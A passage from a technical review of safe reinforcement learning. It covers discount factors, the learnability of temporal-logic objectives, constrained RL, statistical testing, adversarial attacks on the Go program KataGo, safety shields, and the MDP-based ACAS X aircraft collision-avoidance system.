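Even when reinforcement learning converges perfectly, it is guaranteed to find only the policy with the highest reward, and discounting alone can make this a less safe policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 on reaching Goal and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, maximising this reward would maximise the probability of success, but discounting makes a later success worth less. The short route is worth 0.9 and the long route 0.5 / (1 − 0.48γ), so the long route is worth more only if γ is above about 0.926. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning therefore converges to the short route, which crashes with probability 0.1, compared with 0.0385 for the long route.

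A discount factor of 0.95 would be high enough here, but any fixed factor fails in some other model where the safer route is slower. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) cites a general proof that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality. Raising γ also makes learning harder, since by the formula above, going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples needed for the same ε by 1,000.

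People also have to combine everything they want into one reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) notes that an autonomous car may have to meet more than 200 requirements, covering safety, traffic law, comfort and ethics. Weighting them is difficult, and a mistake can make a dangerous policy optimal.

### Why some temporal objectives cannot be learned

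A temporal-logic formula avoids the problem of choosing rewards but introduces a different one. Suppose an agent is in a state with two actions, left and right, and must never enter Crash. One action leads to Goal with probability p, and the other leads to Crash with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. It doesn't know which action is which.

The policy "always go left" is either perfect or certain to crash eventually, and so is "always go right". The agent can tell them apart only after it has seen a move to Goal or Crash. If p is one in a billion, the agent has a 99.9% chance of seeing no such move in a million tries, and it then has to guess. More tries would help with this p, but for any fixed number of tries there is a smaller p that leaves the agent guessing.

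In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) turned this example into a general theorem. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs at least ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁹, this is 2.3 billion. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every model of a given size. They proved that the same holds, even with a simulator that can start from any state, for every formula whose truth can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps, including "always safe" and "eventually reach Goal".

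They also tested several published algorithms on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a nearly optimal policy reliably. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how long to train.

The difficulty disappears if the horizon is finite. Suppose the agent only has to avoid Crash for 1,000 steps, and a crash probability of 0.01 is acceptable. If p is at most 10⁻⁵, either policy is good enough, because even the wrong one crashes with probability at most 0.01. If p is larger, 300,000 tries are enough to identify the right action with probability at least 95%. The agent can therefore stop after 300,000 tries whatever p is. Yang and colleagues proved that every formula with a fixed horizon is learnable in this sense, with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the model.

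Another solution is to know something about the transition probabilities, such as a lower bound. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, then 3,000 tries of an action are enough to see any given one of its transitions with at least 95% probability. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, argue that the numbers of states and actions don't capture how hard a model is to learn. They add a third quantity, the recurrence time T. It is the shortest time by which, under every deterministic memoryless policy, a run has probability at least 1 − ε of having entered a set of states that it will never leave and visited each of them twice.

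Given T, the algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. It assumes that every action it has rarely tried leads to success, so its policies keep trying such actions. It stops when it has enough data on every action that its current policy can reach within T steps.

A known minimum probability gives an upper bound on T, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 10¹² steps. Many models have a much shorter recurrence time, but the user must know this in advance. Whether the user supplies the minimum probability or the recurrence time, the number is an assumption about the real system, so the guarantee fails if an engineer overlooks a fault that occurs once in a billion steps.

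Palasamudram and colleagues developed an algorithm that guesses a lower bound on the smallest transition probability instead of requiring one. In stage k, it assumes that this probability is at least 2^(−k), gathers enough data for that assumption and computes a policy. The guess is eventually low enough, and they proved that, with probability 1, every policy after some finite stage is exactly optimal for reaching a target. However, that stage depends on the true smallest probability and on the gap between the best policies and the next best. The user knows neither, so can't tell whether the current policy is already optimal.

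### Limits on expected cost

Constrained RL separates safety from reward. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected reward subject to

E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at step t and d is the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this formulation to its similarity to the reward objective, which lets algorithms estimate both in much the same way.

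The meaning of the limit depends on how costs are defined. Berducci and Grosu assign a cost of 1 to a violation and then end the run, so the expected cost is the probability of a violation, discounted by how late it occurs. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 has a discounted cost of only 0.37. If every crash happened at step 100, a limit of 0.05 would allow a crash probability of almost 0.14. Without discounting, the limit would directly bound the crash probability, as in the linear program for the short and long routes.

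If runs continue after a violation, the limit applies to an average. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a cost limit of 25 on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. A policy meets the limit if it takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, but also if it is safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe at every step of the other. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during learning has an expected cost within the limit, though single runs may still exceed it.

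*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a whole-episode budget for quantities such as energy use, and limits at every step for avoiding accidents. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers stricter limits, which must hold with probability 1 and not just on average, even during training. Stricter limits usually reduce the reward. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that setting the limit to zero can lead to poor performance.

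Algorithms don't always meet even the average limit. Many adjust a penalty λ during training, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. This can be unstable, as the example with the short and long routes shows. Suppose the agent minimises its expected number of moves plus λ times its crash probability, and the crash limit is 0.05. The short route scores 2 + 0.1λ and the long route about 2.92 + 0.0385λ. The best policy therefore always takes the short route when λ is below about 15, which exceeds the limit, and always takes the long route when λ is higher, which is safer than necessary. The best policy within the limit mixes the two routes, but an algorithm that keeps adjusting λ may swing back and forth between them. The final policy may then violate the limit even if the average over training meets it.

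*CSPO* (2026) measures such behaviour by the share of training rounds after the first 30% in which the average cost exceeds the limit, and also measures how long an algorithm takes to get back below the limit. Its method swings less and recovers faster than standard methods with an adjustable penalty. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that existing algorithms often violate their constraints significantly during training, and identifies underestimated future costs as a key reason. Its method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them, which greatly reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

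Other tests show how much results depend on the task and the cost limit. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, one variant of the method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward on a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared its method with ten established ones on Safety Gymnasium, setting their cost limit to 0. It marks the best reward on each task only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%. That threshold may be reasonable for comparing research methods, but it is far too low for a vehicle. *CRAX* (2026) lets researchers tighten the limit on tasks with costs for collisions, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving a permitted region.

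### What testing can establish

An engineer can also test the policy without considering how it was learned. If the policy fails with probability q in each run, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which is 5% when q is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Total time if each run lasts an hour |
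|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a policy has a failure rate that low per run takes about 3 billion runs if none fail, or 4.7 billion if one does. Testing many vehicles at once shortens the time, and using a simulator shortens it far more, but simulated runs only measure the failure rate in the simulator.

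The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states, so testing works as well for a neural network in a continuous world as for a seven-row table. For a modest safety limit, testing may be the only practical source of evidence. The result is valid only if the runs are independent, come from the conditions in which the policy will operate, and all test the same policy. If a developer retrains the policy after a failure, the count has to start again.

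Choosing among many policies also weakens the result. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies, all with a true failure rate of 3/n, and tests each in n runs. About five will pass without a failure, and the developer might deploy one of these, believing it is safer than the rest. This mistake is easy to make in RL because training produces a long series of slightly different policies. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs corrects for this.

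Testing a new policy is sometimes too dangerous. Berducci and Grosu therefore estimate its performance from runs of an older policy. Each old run counts more if the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions. Their algorithm adopts a new policy only if a high-confidence bound shows that it is safe enough. The method works best when the two policies are similar. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run has a weight of about a million, so a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate.

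A proof that a policy never crashes covers runs in which an opponent picks the circumstances, but a test result doesn't. A policy with an excellent average record can still lose to an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

### How adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Go isolates this problem from the others. The rules give an exact model, the program has access to the whole board, and the only reward is for winning. So if a Go program blunders, the cause can't be a wrong transition probability, a faulty sensor or a badly chosen penalty.

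KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a tree search. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed and let the adversary query it to predict KataGo's replies in its own search. The adversary could not see the network's parameters and could make only legal moves.

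The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

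The adversaries lose to amateur Go players, but they beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that it misjudges. Human experts can learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from ring positions entered by hand. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the defended program took turns training against each other. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that compares distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's does. They then trained new adversaries against each program. One of the results below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

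| Defence | Positions the defended program searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-entered positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-entered positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-entered positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
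| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search often helped, but none of them stopped every new adversary. KataGo's trained defence worked well against the original adversary, so a developer who tested only against that one might have concluded that the problem was solved. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that looked much the same to humans, but the programs' defences did not carry over to them. One adversary found an entirely different attack, which makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly.

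Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, though they don't rule out that another kind of network would help. A program that plays only against itself may seldom reach the positions it evaluates wrongly. This would be an example of the problem with visiting only part of the state space, since nothing ensures that the network's values are right elsewhere.

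*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates transformer layers with KataGo's type of layer. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. The new network is better at recognising rings, but the paper reports no adversary trained against it, which is the test that the earlier defences failed.

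Most environments are less hostile than a Go opponent. Failures caused by weather or worn-out parts aren't aimed at a policy's weaknesses, so a failure rate measured under realistic conditions can be a sound basis for deciding whether to use the policy. It is a poor basis where people have a reason to cause failures, as with a program that guards a computer network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

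## Shields: a computed safety filter around a learning agent

A learned policy can fail in states that neither training nor testing covered, and nobody can check a large neural network in every state. A shield makes that check unnecessary by blocking or replacing the agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs. It is a separate component, computed from a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The agent can choose among the remaining actions by any method. If the shield rules out crashes completely, even a policy trained to cause crashes could not cause one in the model.

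Könighofer and colleagues trace shields to research on reactive systems, programs that continually respond to inputs. They date the first work on shielded reinforcement learning (RL) to 2018. Researchers first tried shields in computer games and have only recently applied them to robots and self-driving cars.

### Computing a shield and attaching it

If a crash must never happen, the shield is a list of permitted actions for each state, computed by solving the safety game. While the agent runs, a program looks up the current state and lets through only the actions on that state's list. The agent always has a safe choice, and the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

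A pre-shield gives the agent the list before it chooses. Some RL algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method for training neural-network policies, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and then replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but it can disrupt learning. Suppose the agent proposes to turn left, the shield makes it turn right, and the agent then earns a reward. If the program credits the reward to turning left, the agent wrongly learns that turning left earned it. The program should instead credit the action that the agent carried out. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one, or with the agent's second choice, so that the shield slows exploration less.

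### Leaving out what does not affect safety

A shield's model can omit everything that affects only the reward, because the shield does not have to find the best policy. In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. A full model must record which dots are left, so each additional dot doubles the number of states, but the dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. For one maze, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) gives about 10⁵⁰ states for the full model and 10¹² for the safety model, which records only the positions of the player and ghosts and whose turn it is.

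An engineer can drop a feature only if it affects neither which states are unsafe nor how the remaining features change. A drone's destination usually meets this condition, but its battery charge does not if an empty battery makes the drone fall.

A model with 10¹² states is still too large to solve at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore looked only ten steps ahead, so each calculation covered only the roughly one million states reachable from the current one. They ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within those ten steps. They computed the risk from each remaining ghost separately and combined the results. This can underestimate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead towards another.

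### When the shield allows some risk

A shield that rules out every risk may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. In the example with Start and Goal, such a shield would permit only waiting. A probabilistic shield allows some risk, but it is not obvious how it should account for risks the agent has already taken.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that passes through four states in a row. In each state it chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure over the four steps must not exceed 0.1. There are three ways to design the shield:

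| Rule for permitting B | Times the agent can take B | Highest total risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could still meet the limit from its current state | 4 | 0.34 | The agent can exceed the limit |
| The agent has not taken B before | 1 | 0.1 | Hard to compute in general, and often cautious |
| Never | 0 | 0 | In other models, may block every action |

The first rule calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that takes B now and A afterwards fails with probability 0.1, which is within the limit. But the calculation ignores the risk taken in earlier steps, so it gives the same result in the next state and the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Over twenty steps, the probability would be about 0.88.

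Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless use the first rule. It naturally extends the absolute shield, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the numbers of states, actions and steps. They object that the second rule blocks actions because of earlier risks that did no harm. This objection is reasonable if the limit is meant to apply afresh at each moment. But the first rule does not enforce a limit on the risk of a whole mission, which a regulator might set.

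The shield that Jansen and colleagues used for Pac-Man compares each action with the safest one available. For example, it can permit any action at most twice as risky as the safest. It always permits at least one action, but it does not limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of poor but permitted choices may violate the requirement with high probability.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proved that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a probability limit without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a reckless one that always ends in a crash, and the crash probability must not exceed 0.5. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, but one that is reckless in both always crashes. When an agent in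 the left room chooses the reckless action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. The shield must therefore block the reckless action in at least one room, which interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only in that room.

At best, such a shield can settle on one room in advance. Heck and colleagues developed a method that starts with a cautious shield and uses recorded runs to gradually permit more actions, until permitting any more would break the limit. In their experiments, these shields were much more permissive than the other safe ones. However, a permissive shield may need a very large set of recorded histories.

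### A risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the limit by making the agent plan in advance how it will use its permitted risk. At every step the agent has a budget, which starts at the limit p. Let β(s) be an upper bound on the smallest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s, with β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe. To take action a in state s with budget q, the agent must assign a budget α(s′) to each possible next state so that

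α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, and Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · α(s′) ≤ q.

If the agent picks its action at random, the sum only has to be at most q on average over its choice.

The budget limits the risk for the same reason a certificate does. It starts at p, equals 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. Since β must be an upper bound, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute it by interval iteration. They also require β(s) to be at least the average of β over the next states under the safest action, so the agent always has a permitted choice.

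In the four-state example, taking B leads to failure with probability 0.1. The failed state has a budget of 1, which uses up the whole 0.1. The next state therefore gets a budget of 0, and the agent has to take A from then on.

In the example with Start and Goal, suppose the crash limit is 0.05. The agent can take the short route with probability 3/16 and assign a budget of 0.1 to Narrow and 1/26 to Wide. The average budget is exactly 0.05, and this is the policy the linear program found. An RL agent can discover this policy by trial and error while the shield keeps every policy the agent tries within the limit.

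Goodall and colleagues describe two simpler schemes. The first fixes an allowance for each step in advance, with a total of at most p. If the agent divides 0.1 equally among four steps, it gets 0.025 per step and can never take B. The second subtracts the risk of each action from the budget and gives every next state its minimum plus what is left. This allows B once, but at Start it blocks the short route because the risk of 0.1 exceeds the budget of 0.05. The agent must then always take the long route, which needs about 2.92 moves on average instead of 2.75.

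The risk budget does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields base their decisions only on what the agent has done so far. With a risk budget, the agent must also commit before the coin toss by assigning a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other.

The guarantee assumes a finite safety model with exactly correct probabilities, but the rewards can be unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is as good as the best policy that meets the limit. If β is only an upper bound, the best shielded policy's reward approaches this optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. These results don't ensure that the RL algorithm will find the best policy.

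The guarantee also covers training, but it only limits the probability of a crash. With p = 0.01 per episode, the agent may crash about ten times in a thousand training episodes, which could be unacceptable on real hardware.

### Experiments with drones, Pac-Man and forklifts

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. They rewarded it for reaching the target and penalised it for collisions and for each step. The shield was absolute and designed for a second drone that tries to cause a collision. The shielded agent never had a collision, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield already handled collision avoidance, the hardest part. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

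In the second experiment, wind had a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course at each step. The shield looked 20 steps ahead and used the first rule from the four-state example, with a limit of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way around them. The drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with the two shields that allowed some risk than with the strictest shield or none.

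Jansen and colleagues tested their Pac-Man shield over 300 training games per maze. The player gained 10 points per dot, lost 1 per step, and gained or lost 500 at the end.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without and with the shield | Games won without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
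| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1 hour | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but the shielded learner won no games in the largest one. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The learner was very simple. Its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close, so a stronger learner might have gained less from the shield.

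In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without meeting other forklifts in narrow corridors. Jansen and colleagues applied the shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings had little further effect.

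Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the risk budget in six environments:

| Environment | States in the safety model | Limit on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a data buffer | 462 | 0.001 |
| Grid with bombs, small | 81 | 0.05 |
| Grid with bombs, large | 900 | 0.05 |
| Crossing lava by a bridge, two versions | 400 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | more than 100,000 | 0.01 |

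The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six environments. In the bomb and bridge environments, it also earned the maximum reward or close to it. Two constrained RL methods seemed to learn the safety requirement too, but neither learned to earn a high reward in every environment.

The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. It was much slower in the bridge environments, where PPO immediately learned to go straight ahead despite the risk. The shielded agent had to find a longer, safer path.

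### Grid-based shields for continuous systems

For a continuous system, an engineer can divide the state space into cells and solve the safety game on the cells. The shield then permits an action in a cell only if every cell the action might lead to is safe. The computationally intensive step is finding all the cells that the system could reach from any point in the current one.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, use a shortcut. They simulate the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends up. With four points per variable, a cell needs 16 simulations for two variables and 64 for three. These are the times for four systems at that setting:

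| System | Cells | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 3.6 million | 19 minutes |
| Cruise control behind another car | 1.5 million | 36 minutes |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 5 hours 23 minutes |

A shield computed this way is not provably safe, because the simulations may miss a possible transition. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues also computed a provably safe shield, using a tool that bounds every state the system could reach. This took 41 hours on the same grid. On a grid with a quarter as many cells, the tool could not prove that any safe strategy existed.

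They tested each of the sampled shields for the ball in a million runs. The agent chose its actions at random, because a trained agent might seldom propose anything unsafe. They found an unsafe run on the coarser grid with only two points per variable, but none with four or more points, or with any setting on the finer grid. After a million safe runs, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about five in a million for random actions. A learned policy might reach a gap in the shield much more often, especially if going there earns a reward.

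Brorholt and colleagues also compared shields active during training with shields added only afterwards. In the cruise-control task, the average cost was 6,912 with the shield active during training and 11,371 with a shield added later that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Choosing the replacements to minimise cost lowered the second figure only to 10,768. An agent that trains without a shield may come to depend on actions that the shield later blocks.

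### What a shield costs

A shield can speed up or slow down learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues) describes an environment with three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third sometimes leads to disaster. An agent that explores at random enters the second region in only a third of its attempts. A shield that blocks the other two makes every attempt useful. But Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield may prevent it from finding a good policy. Convergence theorems still apply with a fixed shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

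An engineer may eventually want to remove a shield that is too cautious. Carr and colleagues found that agents could keep behaving safely if the shield was phased out. If it is removed suddenly, an agent still has to learn to avoid some actions that the shield used to block. Either way, the formal guarantee ends when the shield is switched off.

A shield against crashes also doesn't make the agent do anything useful. Carr and colleagues therefore use shields that keep the agent out of dead ends as well as unsafe states. They proved that the agent reaches its goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action in any state it keeps returning to. The proof doesn't limit how long this could take.

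The shield also needs a fallback for states where no action meets the safety limit. An agent can enter such a state if the model is wrong, or if the model is correct but the shield applies the same risk limit in every state and the agent is unlucky. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Neither restores the guarantee, and braking or landing may itself be dangerous in some places. With a risk budget, the agent needs no fallback as long as the model is correct, because it must give every possible next state a large enough budget in advance.

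Computing the shield is usually the most demanding step. Dropping irrelevant features helps, but the safety model can still suffer from state-space explosion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. They cite Jansen and colleagues, whose shield looks only a few steps ahead and does not limit the risk of a whole run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, and the largest model they tested it on had somewhat more than 100,000 states.

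### Shields without a complete model

Computing an absolute shield requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues proved that a shield against unsafe states remains valid if its model includes every real transition, even if it also includes some that never occur. If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because otherwise a state might appear able to reach the goal only through a transition that never occurs.

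The same approach works for an agent that sees only part of the state. The shield tracks the set of states the agent could be in and permits only actions that are safe for the whole set. Under partial observability, deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, but Carr and colleagues computed shields for several small grid worlds.

Enforcing a limit on probability requires more information. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a set of possible values for each unknown probability from sampled transitions. They then apply the risk budget to the robust MDP, using the worst distribution in each set instead of a known one. If the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits meets the limit. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the claim that the sets contain the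 true probabilities.

With little data, such a shield is very restrictive. In the example with Start and Goal and a crash limit of 0.05, it would let the agent take the long route every time only after about 100,000 observed moves from Wide. The experiments in *Robust Shielding* likewise show rewards rising as the number of samples grows. They also show that shields based on single estimates of the probabilities, without a margin for error, can violate the limit.

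The data have to come from earlier runs or a simulator, and this shield does not protect the agent during their collection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and computes the shield from these estimates. This requires deciding when to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept in order to learn more. The problem is most serious at the beginning, when the agent has hardly any data.

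Other methods replace the model with a neural network, called a critic, that estimates the risk of an action. *ProSh* (2025) combines a critic with a risk budget. Its safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that the agent will safely complete a whole sequence of actions. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer with this method than with a shield that looked only one step ahead, and task performance was similar.

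Goodall and colleagues also describe shields that use a learned simulator to predict what happens after an action. They recommend them when the policy does not have to be provably safe. A learned critic or simulator can greatly reduce accidents, but unless someone can bound its error, the shield gives no guaranteed limit on the crash probability.

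## Aircraft collision avoidance: a policy computed from a Markov decision process

Every large passenger aircraft carries a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The system in use today, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that engineers wrote and refined over decades. Its successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), follows a policy computed from an MDP. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed this policy for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and American and European regulators now allow airliners to use it.

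TCAS extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line and alerts the pilots if the two paths pass too close together. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that this method works less well when people behave unexpectedly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany because one crew obeyed TCAS while the other obeyed a contrary instruction from the air traffic controller. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the first crew, but its rules did not allow this. Engineers later added a rule for that situation. Instead of projecting a single path for each aircraft, an MDP can assign a probability to each of many possible reactions.

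### The model

An early version appears in full in a report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the basic model, the aircraft approach head-on without turning, and the state has five variables:

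| Variable | Grid | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 | 21 |
| Own vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | the same | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | already discrete | 23 |

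Together these give 8.7 million states. The model uses the time to closest approach instead of the distance, so it does not need the closing speed as a sixth variable.

Every second, the system can issue no advisory or advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. It can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or end it. The model assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a change, so the state includes a countdown to the response. When no pilot is carrying out an advisory, both aircraft accelerate vertically at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared.

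The policy minimises the expected total of these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe these values as somewhat arbitrary. One near collision carries the same penalty as a hundred alerts. If the system had only one chance to alert, it would therefore alert only if an advisory lowered the probability of a near collision by more than about 0.01.

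### From the model to a lookup table

To turn the continuous motion into transitions between grid points, the program replaces the random accelerations with five cases. With probability 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In the other four cases, each with probability 1/6, one aircraft accelerates up or down at 3 feet per second squared.

The result usually lies between grid points, so the program divides its probability among the surrounding points according to how close they are. For example, an intruder 230 feet above counts as 200 feet above with probability 0.7 and 300 feet above with probability 0.3. This preserves the average altitude but, unlike the interval abstractions for continuous systems, does not bound the error.

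Dynamic programming then starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost is 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically, and works back one second at a time. This takes less than a minute on one processor core and produces a 263-megabyte table. For the later prototype, Kochenderfer and colleagues report up to 10 million states, about 300 megabytes and 10 minutes.

The table contains the expected cost of every permitted action in each state, not just the best action, because the real state usually lies between grid points and a program can interpolate between costs but not between "climb" and "descend". In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for staying silent and 0.020 for climbing, so the system advised the pilot to descend.

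Some features of the policy came from the optimisation, not from any rule. It issues no first advisory in the last five seconds, because in this model the pilot could not respond in time. If the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some distance apart, it delays the advisory until it is clearer which will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

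### Keeping the grid affordable

Real aircraft also turn, and describing their horizontal motion takes three more variables: the distance between them, their relative speed and the direction of their relative motion. A grid for these three variables has 730,000 points. Combining it with the vertical grid would give more than 150 billion states and a table of over a terabyte.

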